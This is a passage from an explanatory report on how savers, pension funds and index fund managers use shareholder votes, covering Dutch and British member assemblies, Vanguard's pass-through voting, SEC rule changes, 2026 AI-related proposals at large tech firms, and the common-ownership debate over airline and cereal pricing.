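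In 2024 the same fund held an assembly modelled on the citizens' assemblies that governments have used to discuss abortion and climate policy. It invited 20,000 randomly chosen members, and 154 expressed interest. The organisers selected 53 to match the membership in age, income and other respects, and 49 attended. Over three days they heard from experts, discussed sustainable investing in small groups and drafted recommendations. The fund paid each participant 360 euros plus travel and childcare.

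*Investor Democracy* (Bauer, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares participants' answers before and after the assembly. Support for more sustainable investing rose from 23.8 to 62.8 per cent, mainly because people who had held no opinion formed one. The share without an opinion fell from 66.7 to 16.3 per cent, while those who already had a view changed little. The share willing to give up some return went from 55.8 to 53.5 per cent. When justifying their choices, fewer participants relied on fixed principles, such as refusing to own oil companies whatever the effect, and more asked what an investment would achieve.

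The assembly recommended putting 10 per cent of the fund's money into impact investments, in this case loans to unlisted firms for projects with a social or environmental purpose. The board judged that this could reduce pensions and that 49 people could not make that decision for more than a million. It set a ceiling of 5 per cent and put the question to all members in 2025, telling them that returns might be lower and risks higher.

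The fund emailed roughly 220,000 members, and 13,619 of them, about 6 per cent, took part in the vote. Among those with an opinion, 47.9 per cent voted to expand impact investing from 1 per cent of the fund to between 2 and 5 per cent. More than a third preferred to leave it at 1 per cent, and 15.6 per cent wanted to stop it. The board had promised to carry out the most popular option, so it committed the fund to putting an extra 300 million to 1.2 billion euros into impact investments.

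Expansion therefore won without a majority. To test whether the assembly's view would influence other members, the researchers had told 60 per cent of voters that 85 per cent of the participants favoured expansion. This raised support by about 8 percentage points among those voters, and could have added around 5 points to the overall result. The effect was similar whether voters learned that the participants had deliberated for three days or thought they had only filled in a questionnaire.

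The voters were also older, more often male and more right-wing than typical members, according to IPE, a magazine for pension funds. The researchers adjusted the votes for age, sex, income and retirement status, as planned in *Bringing Democracy to Finance* (Smeets, Bauer and colleagues, 2025). That plan did not include an adjustment for political views.

The British workplace pension scheme NEST has held an assembly of 52 savers chosen by lottery. They made 37 recommendations for its investment principles, and IPE reports that they did not see their pensions only as a way to maximise returns. NEST will use the recommendations in its next review of investment objectives, but the savers had no binding vote.

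### Why few small shareholders vote

Most people who own shares directly do not vote, although they can do so without going through a fund. Matthew Illian of United Church Funds, an American church investor, cites a study in which about 71 per cent of individual shareholders did not vote, compared with 9 per cent of institutions.

Hart and colleagues explain this as *rational apathy*. A saver with an index fund may own parts of 500 companies, and her votes will almost never decide anything. In the earlier example, a worker's 2 dollars in a trillion-dollar company carried one 500-billionth of the votes. Even if the outcome matters a lot to her, studying a single proposal takes more time than her vote could justify. People also vote in political elections partly out of duty, but few feel a similar duty to vote at a company's annual meeting.

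### What savers choose when managers let them

The Big Three have tried to reduce this effort through *pass-through voting*. Savers in their programmes normally choose a general policy once rather than voting on each proposal, and the manager votes their portion of the fund's shares accordingly. If a saver chooses nothing, the manager keeps the vote.

BlackRock first offered institutional clients a choice over how their shares are voted. By the end of 2023, clients with 2.6 trillion dollars were eligible, and those with almost 600 billion had taken part. BlackRock opened the programme to some private investors in 2024. State Street also started with institutions, in 2022, and added private investors later. Hart and colleagues note that neither company publishes the proportion of private investors who take part.

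More is known about Vanguard's programme for private investors, which started in 2023. Vanguard says about 40,000 people chose a voting policy in 2024. More than 82,000 had done so by July 2025, according to its report on that year's voting season. The 2025 participants held nearly 9 billion dollars, about 3 per cent of the 264 billion in the eight funds the report covers.

Estimates of the share of people who participate vary more. Hart and colleagues cite a study in which only 2 per cent of the private investors who had the option made a choice, and 40 per cent of those chose to leave the decision to Vanguard, so only about 12 in every 1,000 took their votes away from the manager. Vanguard (2025) reported that participation was on course to pass 10 per cent, but counted only clients who held their funds directly with the company.

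Many more savers now have the option. Vanguard added its oldest index fund to the programme for 2026 (Bloomberg, 2025). In February the programme covered 32 funds, 22 million investors and more than 3.6 trillion dollars, according to *Vanguard Expands Investor Choice Program, Adding 17 Funds* (VISTA Today, 2026). Vanguard (2026) reported that participation again rose significantly during the year.

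The savers who do choose want different things. In 2024, 43 per cent picked Vanguard's own policy, 30.3 per cent followed the company board's recommendations, and 24.4 per cent picked a policy that gives weight to environmental, social and governance (ESG) concerns. The other 2.3 per cent asked Vanguard not to vote on their behalf. A year later Vanguard added a policy from the voting adviser Egan-Jones that avoids supporting ESG proposals, and by Egan-Jones's own account (2025) it became the most popular option from an outside firm.

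Savers' choice of voting policy differed widely by age and sex in 2025. Among investors aged 45 and under, 42 per cent chose the ESG policy. ESG Today's *Vanguard Finds ESG Voting Policy by Far the Most Popular Choice* reports that 28 per cent of women chose that policy and 14 per cent chose the Egan-Jones policy, compared with 16 and 26 per cent of men. No policy attracted more than 35 per cent of all participants. To follow these savers' wishes, a manager would have to split its votes, which pass-through voting allows.

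The programmes give savers limited power. Managers decide which voting policies to offer, and savers cannot write their own. Most of the alternatives come from a few voting advisers, so if many more savers took part, voting power would shift from three large managers to a few advisory firms. Some retirement plans have joined Vanguard's programme, but employers and other plan sponsors made that decision for the more than 100,000 workers involved.

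Hart and colleagues propose that index funds hold assemblies like the Dutch one, in which randomly selected investors would decide how the fund votes on environmental, social and political questions. This would avoid rational apathy, because a few hundred paid participants could study an issue on behalf of millions and would know that their votes counted. Participants would still select themselves, as fewer than one in a hundred of the invited Dutch savers expressed interest.

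### Whom public pension funds serve

People who argue for asking beneficiaries what they want assume that a fund exists to serve its beneficiaries. Fisch and Schwartz dispute this for American state and local pension funds, which had 6.5 trillion dollars in June 2025. Courts and commentators usually expect these funds to maximise their value for public employees and retirees, a view they call "beneficiary primacy". Fisch and Schwartz accept that view for mutual funds, whose investors gain or lose with the market, whereas a retired teacher with a promised pension does not.

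They conclude that a public fund should act as a principal, an owner with purposes of its own, and weigh the interests of employees, taxpayers and local communities. It could then build low-income housing or sell its shares in gun makers without first showing that this would raise returns. Voters who disagreed could remove the officials in charge.

The opposing view dates back at least to 1993, when the legal scholar Roberta Romano argued that political pressures distort public pension funds' decisions and that the funds should concentrate on financial value. These funds hold on average only about 78 per cent of the money they need to pay promised pensions, so a costly social policy could add to a shortfall that future taxpayers will have to cover. The correlation noted earlier between elected or political board members and underfunding is consistent with Romano's argument.

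Fisch and Schwartz are right that a promised pension weakens the usual reason for serving beneficiaries alone. But it also gives taxpayers a strong interest in high returns, because they pay for any shortfall. The argument supports letting elected officials weigh returns against social goals more than it supports any particular social policy. Those officials disagree sharply. Fifteen Republican state finance chiefs criticised BlackRock both for pursuing a climate agenda and for investing in China, while New York City's pension funds have sold their fossil-fuel holdings or plan to cut the emissions of their investments.

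A public fund of this kind would give people some control over companies, but as voters rather than as savers. A New Yorker with no pension has the same vote for comptroller as a retired civil servant. The funds are also too small to direct the American stock market by themselves. Even if they held only American shares, they would own at most about a tenth of it.

### Elections, shopping and the meaning of silence

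Savers who never vote their shares can still influence companies by electing governments that regulate them and by refusing to buy products they object to. Elections have two advantages over shareholder votes. Poor people get the same vote as rich ones, and a law against pollution also binds the rival that would otherwise take a clean company's customers. Hart and Zingales reply that governments often fail to act and that some aims, such as treating workers with dignity, are hard to write into law. Consumer pressure depends on having money to spend, and households have little direct influence over a company that sells only to other businesses, as many suppliers of AI services do.

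Low turnout might also show that savers are content, since someone whose pension is growing has little reason to fill in a form. Among the people who did choose a voting policy at Vanguard in 2024, and so had at least looked at the alternatives, nearly three-quarters sided with Vanguard or with company boards.

The Dutch evidence suggests that many of the other savers have never considered the question. Focus groups before the assembly indicated that some members did not know the fund invested their contributions, so they can hardly have approved of how it did so. Professional Pensions' *Nest convenes member assembly to help shape investment decisions* reports NEST's finding that savers who rarely engage with their pension still have strong views on how it is invested. NEST organised that assembly and has reason to think well of it, but the Dutch participants also formed opinions quickly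 once they had information and time. Most savers have had neither, so their silence gives a fund very little guidance on how to vote.

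## How asset managers use the votes they hold

When savers have not chosen a voting policy, their fund's manager decides how to vote their shares. At most large American companies, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have more of these votes than any other manager. According to Illian, they are the top shareholders in over 75 per cent of the companies in the S&P 500 index.

### How much of the vote the Big Three cast

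Illian puts the Big Three's combined stake at 15 to 16 per cent of the S&P 500. Goswami (2025), in *Activist investors are losing the Big Three*, puts it at roughly 20 per cent of the American stock market. In *The Specter of the Giant Three* (2019), the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst found an average combined stake of just over 20 per cent in S&P 500 companies and calculated that the three managers cast about 25 per cent of the votes at annual meetings.

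The estimates probably differ because they count different things. An average across companies gives a medium-sized manufacturer the same weight as Alphabet, but a total by value depends heavily on a few giant companies. Founders still own large parts of several of them. Some counts may also leave out the accounts that managers run for pension plans, and the highest figures count votes cast rather than shares owned.

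The Big Three's share of votes cast is larger than their share of ownership because many other holders don't vote. Suppose institutions own 70 of a company's 100 shares and individuals own 30. In the study Illian cites, 9 per cent of institutions' shares and 71 per cent of individuals' shares went unvoted. At those rates, holders would cast about 72 votes, and a group of managers that voted all 20 of its shares would cast 28 per cent of them. Illian also reports Bebchuk and Hirst's finding that BlackRock and Vanguard cast more than 20 per cent of votes in 2021 on holdings of about 12 per cent. At the non-voting rates above, holdings of 12 per cent would produce only about 17 per cent of votes, so part of that gap probably comes from how the holdings were measured.

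With a quarter of the votes, the Big Three can decide many close contests. If they cast 25 of every 100 votes, a proposal needs a third of the other 75 to pass when all three back it, and two-thirds when all three oppose it.

Bebchuk and Hirst expected this power to grow. The average stake had roughly quadrupled since 1998, and they projected that if the trend continued, a "Giant Three" would cast about a third of the votes in S&P 500 companies within a decade and about 40 per cent within two decades. Goswami's figure for 2025 suggests that growth has slowed, although it covers a wider market. Alliance Advisors' *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Preview* notes that the Big Three have also split their stewardship teams, so funds under the same manager may now vote differently.

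### What a manager earns from better stewardship

*Stewardship* means an investor's voting and its private talks with the companies it holds. Bebchuk and Hirst argue that index fund managers have too little reason to spend money on it. Suppose a fund holds 1 billion dollars of a company's shares, and careful stewardship raises the value of those shares by 1 per cent. The fund's savers gain 10 million dollars. A manager that charges 0.05 per cent a year gains 5,000 dollars a year, as its fee on the holding rises from 500,000 to 505,000 dollars.

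If the manager kept the holding for 20 years, it would collect an extra 100,000 dollars, or 1 per cent of the savers' gain. Stewardship that costs more than that loses the manager money, even though savers would benefit from work costing 50 times as much. An activist hedge fund, which buys shares in order to change a company and often keeps about a fifth of the profit, would earn 2 million dollars from the same improvement.

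Competition between managers makes the problem worse. A rival index fund holds the same company in the same proportion, so its savers also gain 1 per cent even though it spent nothing. The manager that did the work cannot advertise a better return. If it raises its fee to cover the cost, its savers do worse than the rival's.

Managers also depend on companies for business, because employers choose who runs their workers' retirement plans. At the same fee, a $2 billion plan pays $1 million a year, or 200 times the reward in the example. A manager could therefore lose far more by annoying a client's chief executive than it could earn by improving the client's performance, even if nobody threatened to move the plan.

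The first good reply to this argument is that large managers own shares in thousands of companies, so they can spread the cost. A manager with 5 trillion dollars in shares would earn an extra 25 million dollars a year if its stewardship raised their value by 1 per cent, enough to pay for a sizeable team. But scale helps most with policies that a manager can write once and apply everywhere, such as opposing unequal voting rights. It gives a manager much less reason to study how one company trains its AI systems.

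The second reply is that voting records miss much of a manager's influence, because a company that expects to lose a vote may give way before the meeting. Shareholders often withdraw a proposal after the company has agreed to part of it. They had withdrawn 132 environmental and social proposals for 2025 meetings by the end of that June, but only 54 for 2026 meetings by the same point a year later, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus* (2026). The number probably fell mainly because shareholders submitted fewer proposals. The same account suggests that companies have also become less willing to negotiate, because they expect these proposals to get few votes. If so, the threat of a vote does influence companies in private, but it has less influence when managers stop voting for such proposals.

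### How the managers voted

The fullest record comes from the research firm Morningstar. Its *US Proxy-Voting Trends*, by Stewart, analysed 6.2 million voting decisions by funds at more than 500 large and medium-sized American companies. Each year in the table ends on 30 June.

| Average support, per cent | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Three, for management's resolutions | 96.0 | 98.0 | 98.7 |
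| Big Three, for shareholders' resolutions | about 9 | about 9 | 7.5 |
| 40 smaller American managers, for shareholders' resolutions | 38.2 | 34.6 | 28.8 |
| All shareholders, for environmental and social proposals | 18.8 | 15.2 | 11.6 |

The first row is weak evidence of deference to management, because about 78 per cent of management's resolutions are director elections, most of them uncontested. Even a demanding investor would approve most of them. The comparison with smaller managers is more informative, because they voted on shareholders' resolutions at the same companies and supported them about four times as often as the Big Three.

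Contested elections, in which an outside shareholder nominates *dissident* directors to replace some of the board's candidates, are a harder test. In 2025, Vanguard voted for 8.6 per cent of dissident nominees, State Street for 11 per cent and BlackRock for 14 per cent, according to figures from the data provider Diligent reported by Goswami. Only one campaign that year won the support of all three. Some of the nominees they did not support may have been poor candidates, but the Big Three had backed several high-profile campaigns in the 2010s and early 2020s.

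Votes on executive pay show that running index funds does not by itself make an asset manager defer to company management. According to Illian, Vanguard approved 97.6 per cent of American companies' pay packages in the year to June 2025, State Street 96.6 per cent and BlackRock 94 per cent. Legal & General, a British firm that also runs large index funds, approved 9 per cent. It votes against the pay package of any S&P 500 company whose chief executive earns more than 300 times the median employee's pay and whose shares have lagged the index over three years. It also voted against the package at Starbucks, citing the inequality between the chief executive's pay of 95.8 million dollars and a typical barista's 32,000.

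A policy like that costs little to apply to hundreds of companies, so low fees cannot fully explain why the Big Three don't have one. Their clients' expectations and the politics of their home country probably matter too. Their savers may also approve of the current approach. Most of the Vanguard investors who selected a voting policy in 2024 chose to follow Vanguard or company boards.

The Big Three's support for environmental and social proposals began to fall before the government changed the rules in 2025. Morningstar's *Proxy Voting Insights* found that BlackRock's support for "key" resolutions on these subjects dropped from 50 per cent in 2022 to 38 per cent in 2023, and Vanguard's from 23 per cent to 8, while State Street's rose. Together, the ten largest American managers reduced their support most in the year to June 2024, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's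 *Sustainability* (2026).

In 2026 the number of shareholder proposals fell much more than support for them. Shareholders of American companies voted on 331 governance and sustainability proposals in the year to June, about half as many as in 2024, according to Morningstar's *6 Charts on Sustainability and Governance Proxy-Voting Trends in 2026*. Opponents of ESG investing filed a fifth of them and won average support of only 2.2 per cent. Excluding those proposals, average support for environmental and social resolutions rose slightly, from 16.8 to 18 per cent. But fewer than 100 such resolutions remained, down from over 300 two years earlier, and these may have been the most persuasive. No environmental proposal won a majority in 2025 or 2026, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The 2026 Proxy Season*.

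### Political pressure and new rules

Republican politicians and business groups have targeted the Big Three since May 2021, when the hedge fund Engine No. 1 replaced three directors of ExxonMobil in a campaign about climate change. These critics argue that the managers have abused their market power to promote sustainability. The investor coalition Climate Action 100+ had supported the campaign. BlackRock joined the coalition in 2020, but it and State Street largely withdrew in early 2024. Vanguard never joined.

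The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, has since made it riskier for large managers to press companies. An investor with more than 5 per cent of a company must disclose its stake. If it does not intend to influence control of the company, it can file a short form, Schedule 13G. Otherwise it must file the much more demanding Schedule 13D. The Big Three are among the largest shareholders of most S&P 500 companies, so losing the right to use the short form would give them a great deal of work.

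In February 2025 the SEC made it harder for managers that press companies on environmental and social issues to use the short form. *SEC spares fund giants charges but warns on Exxon climate campaign* (Almazora, 2026) reports that BlackRock and Vanguard temporarily held fewer meetings with companies. The SEC clarified in September 2026 that managers could hold routine talks with companies and still use the short form. Alliance Advisors nevertheless describes investors as more guarded in meetings and less open about how they intend to vote. For 2026 all three managers removed board diversity from their voting policies and reduced the sustainability disclosures they expect from companies, according to Weil's *Updated for 2026 Proxy Season*.

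In October 2026 the SEC published the results of an investigation into the Exxon vote. It brought no charges against the Big Three, but warned that if a manager belongs to a group that promotes dissident directors, that could count against it when it wants to use the short form. Almazora notes that pension funds in the coalition had pushed the asset managers to take tougher positions. This is one of the clearest cases of asset owners trying to direct the managers who vote on their behalf, and the SEC's warning makes it riskier for managers to do what the owners ask.

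The SEC has a reasonable point, since the short disclosure form is meant for investors who do not try to influence control, and helping to replace directors comes close to that. Many savers in these funds also never asked for a climate campaign. But the rule applies only to investors with more than 5 per cent of a company's shares, so it most constrains the managers with the most votes. A manager with 8 per cent has to choose its words carefully when it presses a company, a concern that a small church pension plan does not have.

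Other changes affect which questions reach a vote. Under the SEC's Rule 14a-8, a company must put a qualifying shareholder's proposal on the ballot it sends to all shareholders. SEC staff used to advise companies on which proposals they could leave out, but largely stopped in November 2025. They ended the remaining reviews on 14 August 2026, according to Keel, May and colleagues in *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review*.

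In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude 12 shareholder proposals from its ballot, and four of them still went to a vote. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and none of them went to a vote, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), an article from one of the main firms that advise investors on voting.

In September 2026 the SEC proposed abolishing Rule 14a-8 and leaving shareholder proposals to state law and companies' own governing documents. In *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), it argues, among other reasons, that the rule exceeds its legal authority and has held back the development of state law. Shareholder advocates were still lobbying Congress against the plan on 1 December, using talking points that McRitchie published in *Lobby Day* (2026). Microsoft has agreed to preserve its shareholders' right to make proposals through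 2027 whatever the SEC decides (Holloway, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*, 2026).

The SEC then issued its *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*. Under this guidance, an index fund manager and its client can agree that the manager will abstain from every vote, including those on mergers and contested elections. The manager may also vote in the same proportions as the other shareholders, which is called *mirror voting*, or let savers choose. *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* (Almazora, 2026) quotes the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, urging managers to "break with the status quo".

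Morningstar concluded that shareholders' proposals would do somewhat better if the Big Three stopped voting, according to Responsible Investor's *Shareholder activists have better odds if Big 3 stop voting, says Morningstar*. By Stewart's figures, the average proposal in 2025 won 19.7 per cent of the vote, while support among the Big Three averaged 7.5 per cent. If the Big Three cast a quarter of all votes, average support among other shareholders was about 24 per cent. Removing the Big Three would therefore raise average support by roughly 4 percentage points, which would change the result only in close votes.

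Abstaining would also increase the power of everyone who still votes. A founder with 15 of every 100 votes cast would have 20 per cent of the remaining votes if index funds withdrew 25. The concentrated power that worried Bebchuk and Hirst would shrink, but savers in those funds would lose even the indirect influence they now have, unless they had chosen their own voting policy.

### Shareholder proposals about AI

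Shareholder votes at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft directly test whether savers' shares influence the companies that build and sell AI systems. According to Glass Lewis, shareholders at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta voted on at least ten AI-related proposals in 2026, the first time the number had reached double digits. Average support was 7.6 per cent, down from 9.8 per cent in 2025 and 21.4 per cent in 2024.

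Most of the proposals asked for information. One asked Amazon, Alphabet and Meta to report on how they would meet their climate commitments "given the massively growing energy demand from artificial intelligence and data centers". All three boards opposed it, arguing that they already disclosed enough (Insurance Journal, 2026). It won 18.4 per cent of the vote at Amazon, 7.4 per cent at Alphabet and 6.9 per cent at Meta.

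Each Amazon share carries one vote, but the founders of Alphabet and Meta hold *super-voting shares*, which carry ten votes each. At Alphabet, these Class B shares make up 6.9 per cent of all shares but carry 58.9 per cent of the votes. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together control 52.7 per cent of the votes, so no proposal they both oppose can pass.

*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), by the data company sec-api.io, estimates how Alphabet's shares outside Class B were voted. It assumes that every Class B share was voted as the board recommended, and subtracts those votes. For example, the proposal on AI training data won 1.51 billion of 12.37 billion votes, or 12.2 per cent. Without the 8.36 billion Class B votes, it won 37.6 per cent of the remaining 4.01 billion.

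| Proposal at Alphabet, June 2026 | Official support, per cent | Estimate without Class B shares, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Report on water use in AI development | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| Give the board's audit committee formal oversight of AI | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Report on climate goals and data centres' energy use | 7.3 | 22.6 |
| Report on risks from AI-generated misinformation | 9.3 | 28.6 |
| Report on oversight of data used to train AI | 12.2 | 37.6 |
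| One vote for every share | 31.1 | 95.9 |

The founders' shares made support for the AI proposals look much weaker than it was, but all of those proposals would have failed even without the founders' shares. Only the proposal for equal voting rights would have passed. A large manager can also judge that kind of proposal once and support it at every company.

Companies publish vote totals but not how each shareholder voted. The totals still limit how the large managers can have voted. BlackRock, Alphabet's largest disclosed outside shareholder, had 2.5 per cent of all votes, or about 355 million. The water proposal received only 185 million, so BlackRock cannot have backed it with its whole stake. The proposal on the audit committee received 461 million. If BlackRock cast all its votes for that proposal, only about 106 million came from other shareholders, too few to include the whole stake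 of a second manager of similar size.

The proposal for equal voting rights, by contrast, drew strong support from outside shareholders. Even if every Class B share not owned by directors and executives was voted in favour, about 80 per cent of the other votes cast must have been too. That figure would be hard to reach without some of the largest index managers. They were apparently willing to oppose Alphabet's founders on a general principle of shareholders' rights, but much less willing to do so on how the company oversees AI.

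The Canadian investor group SHARE filed the audit committee proposal for the pension plan of the United Church of Canada. The proposal asked Alphabet's audit committee to review AI risks that could affect the human rights of users and others, according to PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. Alphabet replied that it had already created a risk and compliance committee in October 2025. That might be an example of a company acting before a vote, but there is no evidence that the pension plan's request caused it. Glass Lewis suggests that some investors may have voted no because audit committees already have too much to do, not because they opposed overseeing AI.

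The training-data proposal came from a conservative group, the National Legal and Policy Center, and won more support than any other AI proposal at both Alphabet and Meta. At Meta it won 10.2 per cent of the vote. The founder's side controls 60.8 per cent of Meta's votes, so if all of those went against the proposal, it won at least 26 per cent of the rest. Small shareholders rarely vote, so some institutions must have supported it.

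Founders' shares cannot explain the results at Amazon. The climate proposal won 18.4 per cent of the vote, slightly less than the 20.1 per cent it won in 2025. A proposal for an AI advisory council representing workers received almost no votes, so no large manager or pension fund can have voted all its shares for it.

Most of these proposals would have produced only a report, even if they had won a majority. None of the AI proposals in the table would have required Alphabet to build different systems or turn away a customer. Savers who wanted those changes would have to persuade the board or replace directors, and the founders hold enough votes to decide who sits on Alphabet's board.

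Microsoft has no super-voting shares, so its large outside shareholders could decide the result of a vote. In 2025, over 26 per cent of the vote supported a proposal asking Microsoft to assess how well it checks whether customers, including armed forces, use its AI and cloud services to commit human rights abuses. Shareholders will vote on it again on 8 December 2026. The order of nuns leading the campaign and the 55 other shareholders who filed the proposal with them hold more than 300 million dollars of Microsoft shares, almost four times as much as the year before, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). That is still a tiny fraction of the company, and they cannot win without the votes of large asset managers.

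## When the same funds own competing companies

The asset managers with the most votes at Microsoft also hold large stakes in Amazon and Alphabet, its main rivals in cloud computing. Ownership overlaps in a similar way in most American industries, because an index fund buys every company in its index. Economists call this *common ownership*, and some suspect that it weakens competition. An investor with shares in only one airline wants it to take passengers from the others, but an investor with shares in all of them gains little when a passenger switches and loses when the airlines cut fares to compete for passengers. According to the *common-ownership hypothesis*, company managers take this into account and compete less hard, even though none of these investors controls a company. The economist Julio Rotemberg set out the theory in 1984.

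### The weight on a rival's profit

In the standard model, a company maximises its own profit. Under the hypothesis, company *i* instead maximises

*π_i + Σ (k_ij × π_j)*

Here *π_i* is company *i*'s own profit, *π_j* is the profit of a rival *j*, and the sum runs over all rivals. The *profit weight* *k_ij* is the value that *i*'s managers place on a dollar of *j*'s profit, compared with a dollar of *i*'s. A weight of 0 gives the standard model, and with a weight of 1 the company behaves as if it had merged with its rival.

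Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2020), in *Theory and Measurement of Common Ownership*, derive the weight from two assumptions. A shareholder's return is the sum of its stakes in different companies, each multiplied by that company's profit. Managers then maximise a weighted average of their shareholders' returns, which implies that

*k_ij = Σ (g_is × b_js) / Σ (g_is × b_is)*

Both sums run over every shareholder *s*. Shareholder *s* owns a fraction *b_is* of company *i* and a fraction *b_js* of company *j*, and has influence *g_is* on the managers of company *i*. The weight is high when the shareholders who influence company *i* also own a lot of company *j*. Nobody can observe influence directly, so most studies assume a shareholder's influence on a company equals its stake in that company.

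Suppose an index fund owns 30 per cent of company A and 30 per cent of its only rival, company B. A's founder owns another 20 per cent of A and none of B, and thousands of small investors own the rest of both companies. The top of the fraction is the fund's stake in A times its stake in B, 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. The bottom is the fund's stake in A squared plus the founder's stake in A squared, 0.09 + 0.04, or 0.13. The small investors add almost nothing, because the formula squares their tiny stakes. A's weight on B's profit is therefore 0.09 / 0.13, or about 0.69.

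Companies A and B each sell 100 units at 10 dollars, and each unit costs 6 dollars to make. If A cut its price to 9 dollars and B kept its price at 10, A would sell 150 units. Of the extra 50, 30 would go to B's customers and 20 to people who had not bought from either company.

| | Before the cut | After the cut | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's profit | 100 × 4 = 400 | 150 × 3 = 450 | +50 |
| B's profit | 100 × 4 = 400 | 70 × 4 = 280 | −120 |
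| A's objective, separate owners (weight 0) | 400 | 450 | +50 |
| A's objective, shared owners (weight 0.69) | 676 | 643 | −33 |

A cuts its price if the companies have separate owners, but if they share owners it does not, because any weight above 50 / 120, or about 0.42, makes the cut unattractive. Without the cut, A's 100 existing customers and the 30 who would have switched each pay a dollar more. This happens without the companies agreeing on prices or discussing them.

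The weight in the example also depends heavily on the assumption about influence. If the founder sold the stake to small investors, A's weight on B would rise to almost 1, although the fund would still own only 30 per cent of A, because the formula would give the fund complete control. Shareholders with extra votes can lower the weight. If influence follows votes, the weight should be much lower at Alphabet, which its founders control, than at Microsoft.

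### Airline fares

The hypothesis attracted wide attention after José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu released a study of American airlines in 2014. *“Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership” at Seven Years* (Tecu 2021) describes it as potentially the first empirical evidence that common ownership was reducing competition. The researchers compared each route with itself over time to see whether fares rose when the airlines flying it came to share more of their owners. *Anti-Competitive Effects Of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu 2017) reports that they did. The researchers' widely quoted estimate was that fares were 3 to 7 per cent higher than they would have been under separate ownership. At that rate, a family that spends 1,000 dollars a year on flights pays about 30 to 65 dollars extra.

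Investors might buy airline shares because they expect fares to rise, which would produce the same correlation. The researchers therefore separately examined the ownership changes caused by BlackRock's 2009 purchase of a rival asset manager, Barclays Global Investors. BlackRock did not buy that business for its airline shares, and fares still rose more on the routes where the merger had increased common ownership.

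Critics have mainly attacked the airline study's measure of concentration. Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage market share and adding the squares. If companies A and B each have half the market, the total is 5,000 points. The airline study used a modified index that takes the weight each company puts on another's profit, multiplies it by both companies' market shares, and adds the results to that total. A's weight on B is 0.69 and B's weight on A is about 1, because B has no founder, so common ownership adds about 4,200 points. For airlines, Azar and colleagues found an addition ten times as large as the increase that American authorities presumed likely to strengthen market power.

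The index also contains market shares, which can change along with fares for reasons unrelated to ownership. If travellers come to prefer one airline's timetable, its share of the route grows and it can charge more. The index then changes without any change in ownership. Backus and colleagues add that the index comes from a model in which companies choose how much to sell. If companies compete by setting prices instead, a study can find an effect of common ownership where none exists, or one with the wrong sign.

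Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone re-examined the airline data and concluded that common ownership had no anticompetitive effect. They ran placebo tests, which replace the supposed cause with something that should make no difference, and attributed the correlation between common ownership and fares to the airlines' market shares rather than their ownership. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu dispute that the tests justify this conclusion. An earlier study by Kennedy, O'Brien, Song and Waehrer, which modelled airline pricing more explicitly, also found no evidence that common ownership raised fares.

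Azar himself later qualified the original result. In *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, he and Xavier Vives separated investors' stakes in rival airlines from their stakes in other industries. An owner of the whole market also owns companies that lose when travel becomes expensive, such as hotels and firms that send staff on business trips. Fares rose with common ownership among airlines but fell with common ownership across industries. On balance, Azar and Vives predict higher fares on some routes but not all. Ownership by the Big Three was associated with lower fares, while common ownership by other shareholders was associated with higher fares.

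If that finding is right, it is a mistake to blame index funds in particular for high fares. A fund that specialises in transport companies has more to gain from weak competition between airlines than a fund that owns everything does. But the comparison also relies on correlations, so it does not settle the dispute about the original study.

### Large companies and breakfast cereal

Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2019), in *Common Ownership in America*, calculated profit weights for every pair of companies in the S&P 500. The average rose from just over 0.2 in 1980 to almost 0.7 in 2017, close to company A's weight in the example. Diversified investing of all kinds caused most of the rise, with BlackRock and Vanguard only the latest examples. Assuming that large investors had more or less influence than their stakes suggest made little difference to the average by 2017.

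Managers would use these weights if the hypothesis were true, but some of them are hard to believe. Suppose a fund is the only large shareholder of two companies and owns 10 per cent of the first and 15 per cent of the second. The first company's weight on the second is then 0.10 × 0.15 / 0.10², or 1.5. Its managers would willingly give the second company a dollar, because the fund would lose 10 cents and gain 15. The first company's other shareholders would lose money. By 2017, over a tenth of S&P 500 companies would have been passing profits to other companies in this way. Backus and colleagues call such predictions "unrealistically strong" and conclude that the theory has large gaps in its account of how shareholders influence managers.

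The same three economists then tested the hypothesis on American breakfast cereal. Cereal makers have different kinds of owners. Kellogg's largest shareholder, for example, was a charitable foundation with little reason to worry about the profits of General Mills. If the theory is right, the companies should therefore price differently from one another. The researchers used supermarket data to estimate how shoppers respond to prices. From this they worked out what each cereal would have to cost to make if companies maximised only their own profit, and what it would have to cost if they used the profit weights. The first set of costs was more plausible, so they rejected common-ownership pricing.

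This is a better test than the airline regressions because it compares two complete explanations of prices and does not depend on a concentration index. But it covers only one industry, in which a few well-known brands have competed for decades. Backus and colleagues also cite a study of retail banking by Gramlich and Grundl, which found no strong direct relationship between prices and profit weights.

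Share prices provide some evidence on the other side. When a company joins a stock index, index funds that already own its rivals have to buy it. Lysle Boller and Fiona Scott Morton found that the rivals' shares then moved in unusual ways, and that profit weights matched these movements better than simpler measures of shared ownership did. Investors may have expected the companies to compete less, but they could have been wrong, and the result does not show what happened to consumer prices.

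Competition from a company with different owners limits any harm. Backus and colleagues simulated the arrival of a rival without shared shareholders, such as a private or foreign-owned firm, and found that it did more to reduce the effect on prices than breaking up the large asset managers. Barring those managers from corporate governance would also have a large effect, but then they could not help discipline bad management.

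### Managers' pay as the mechanism

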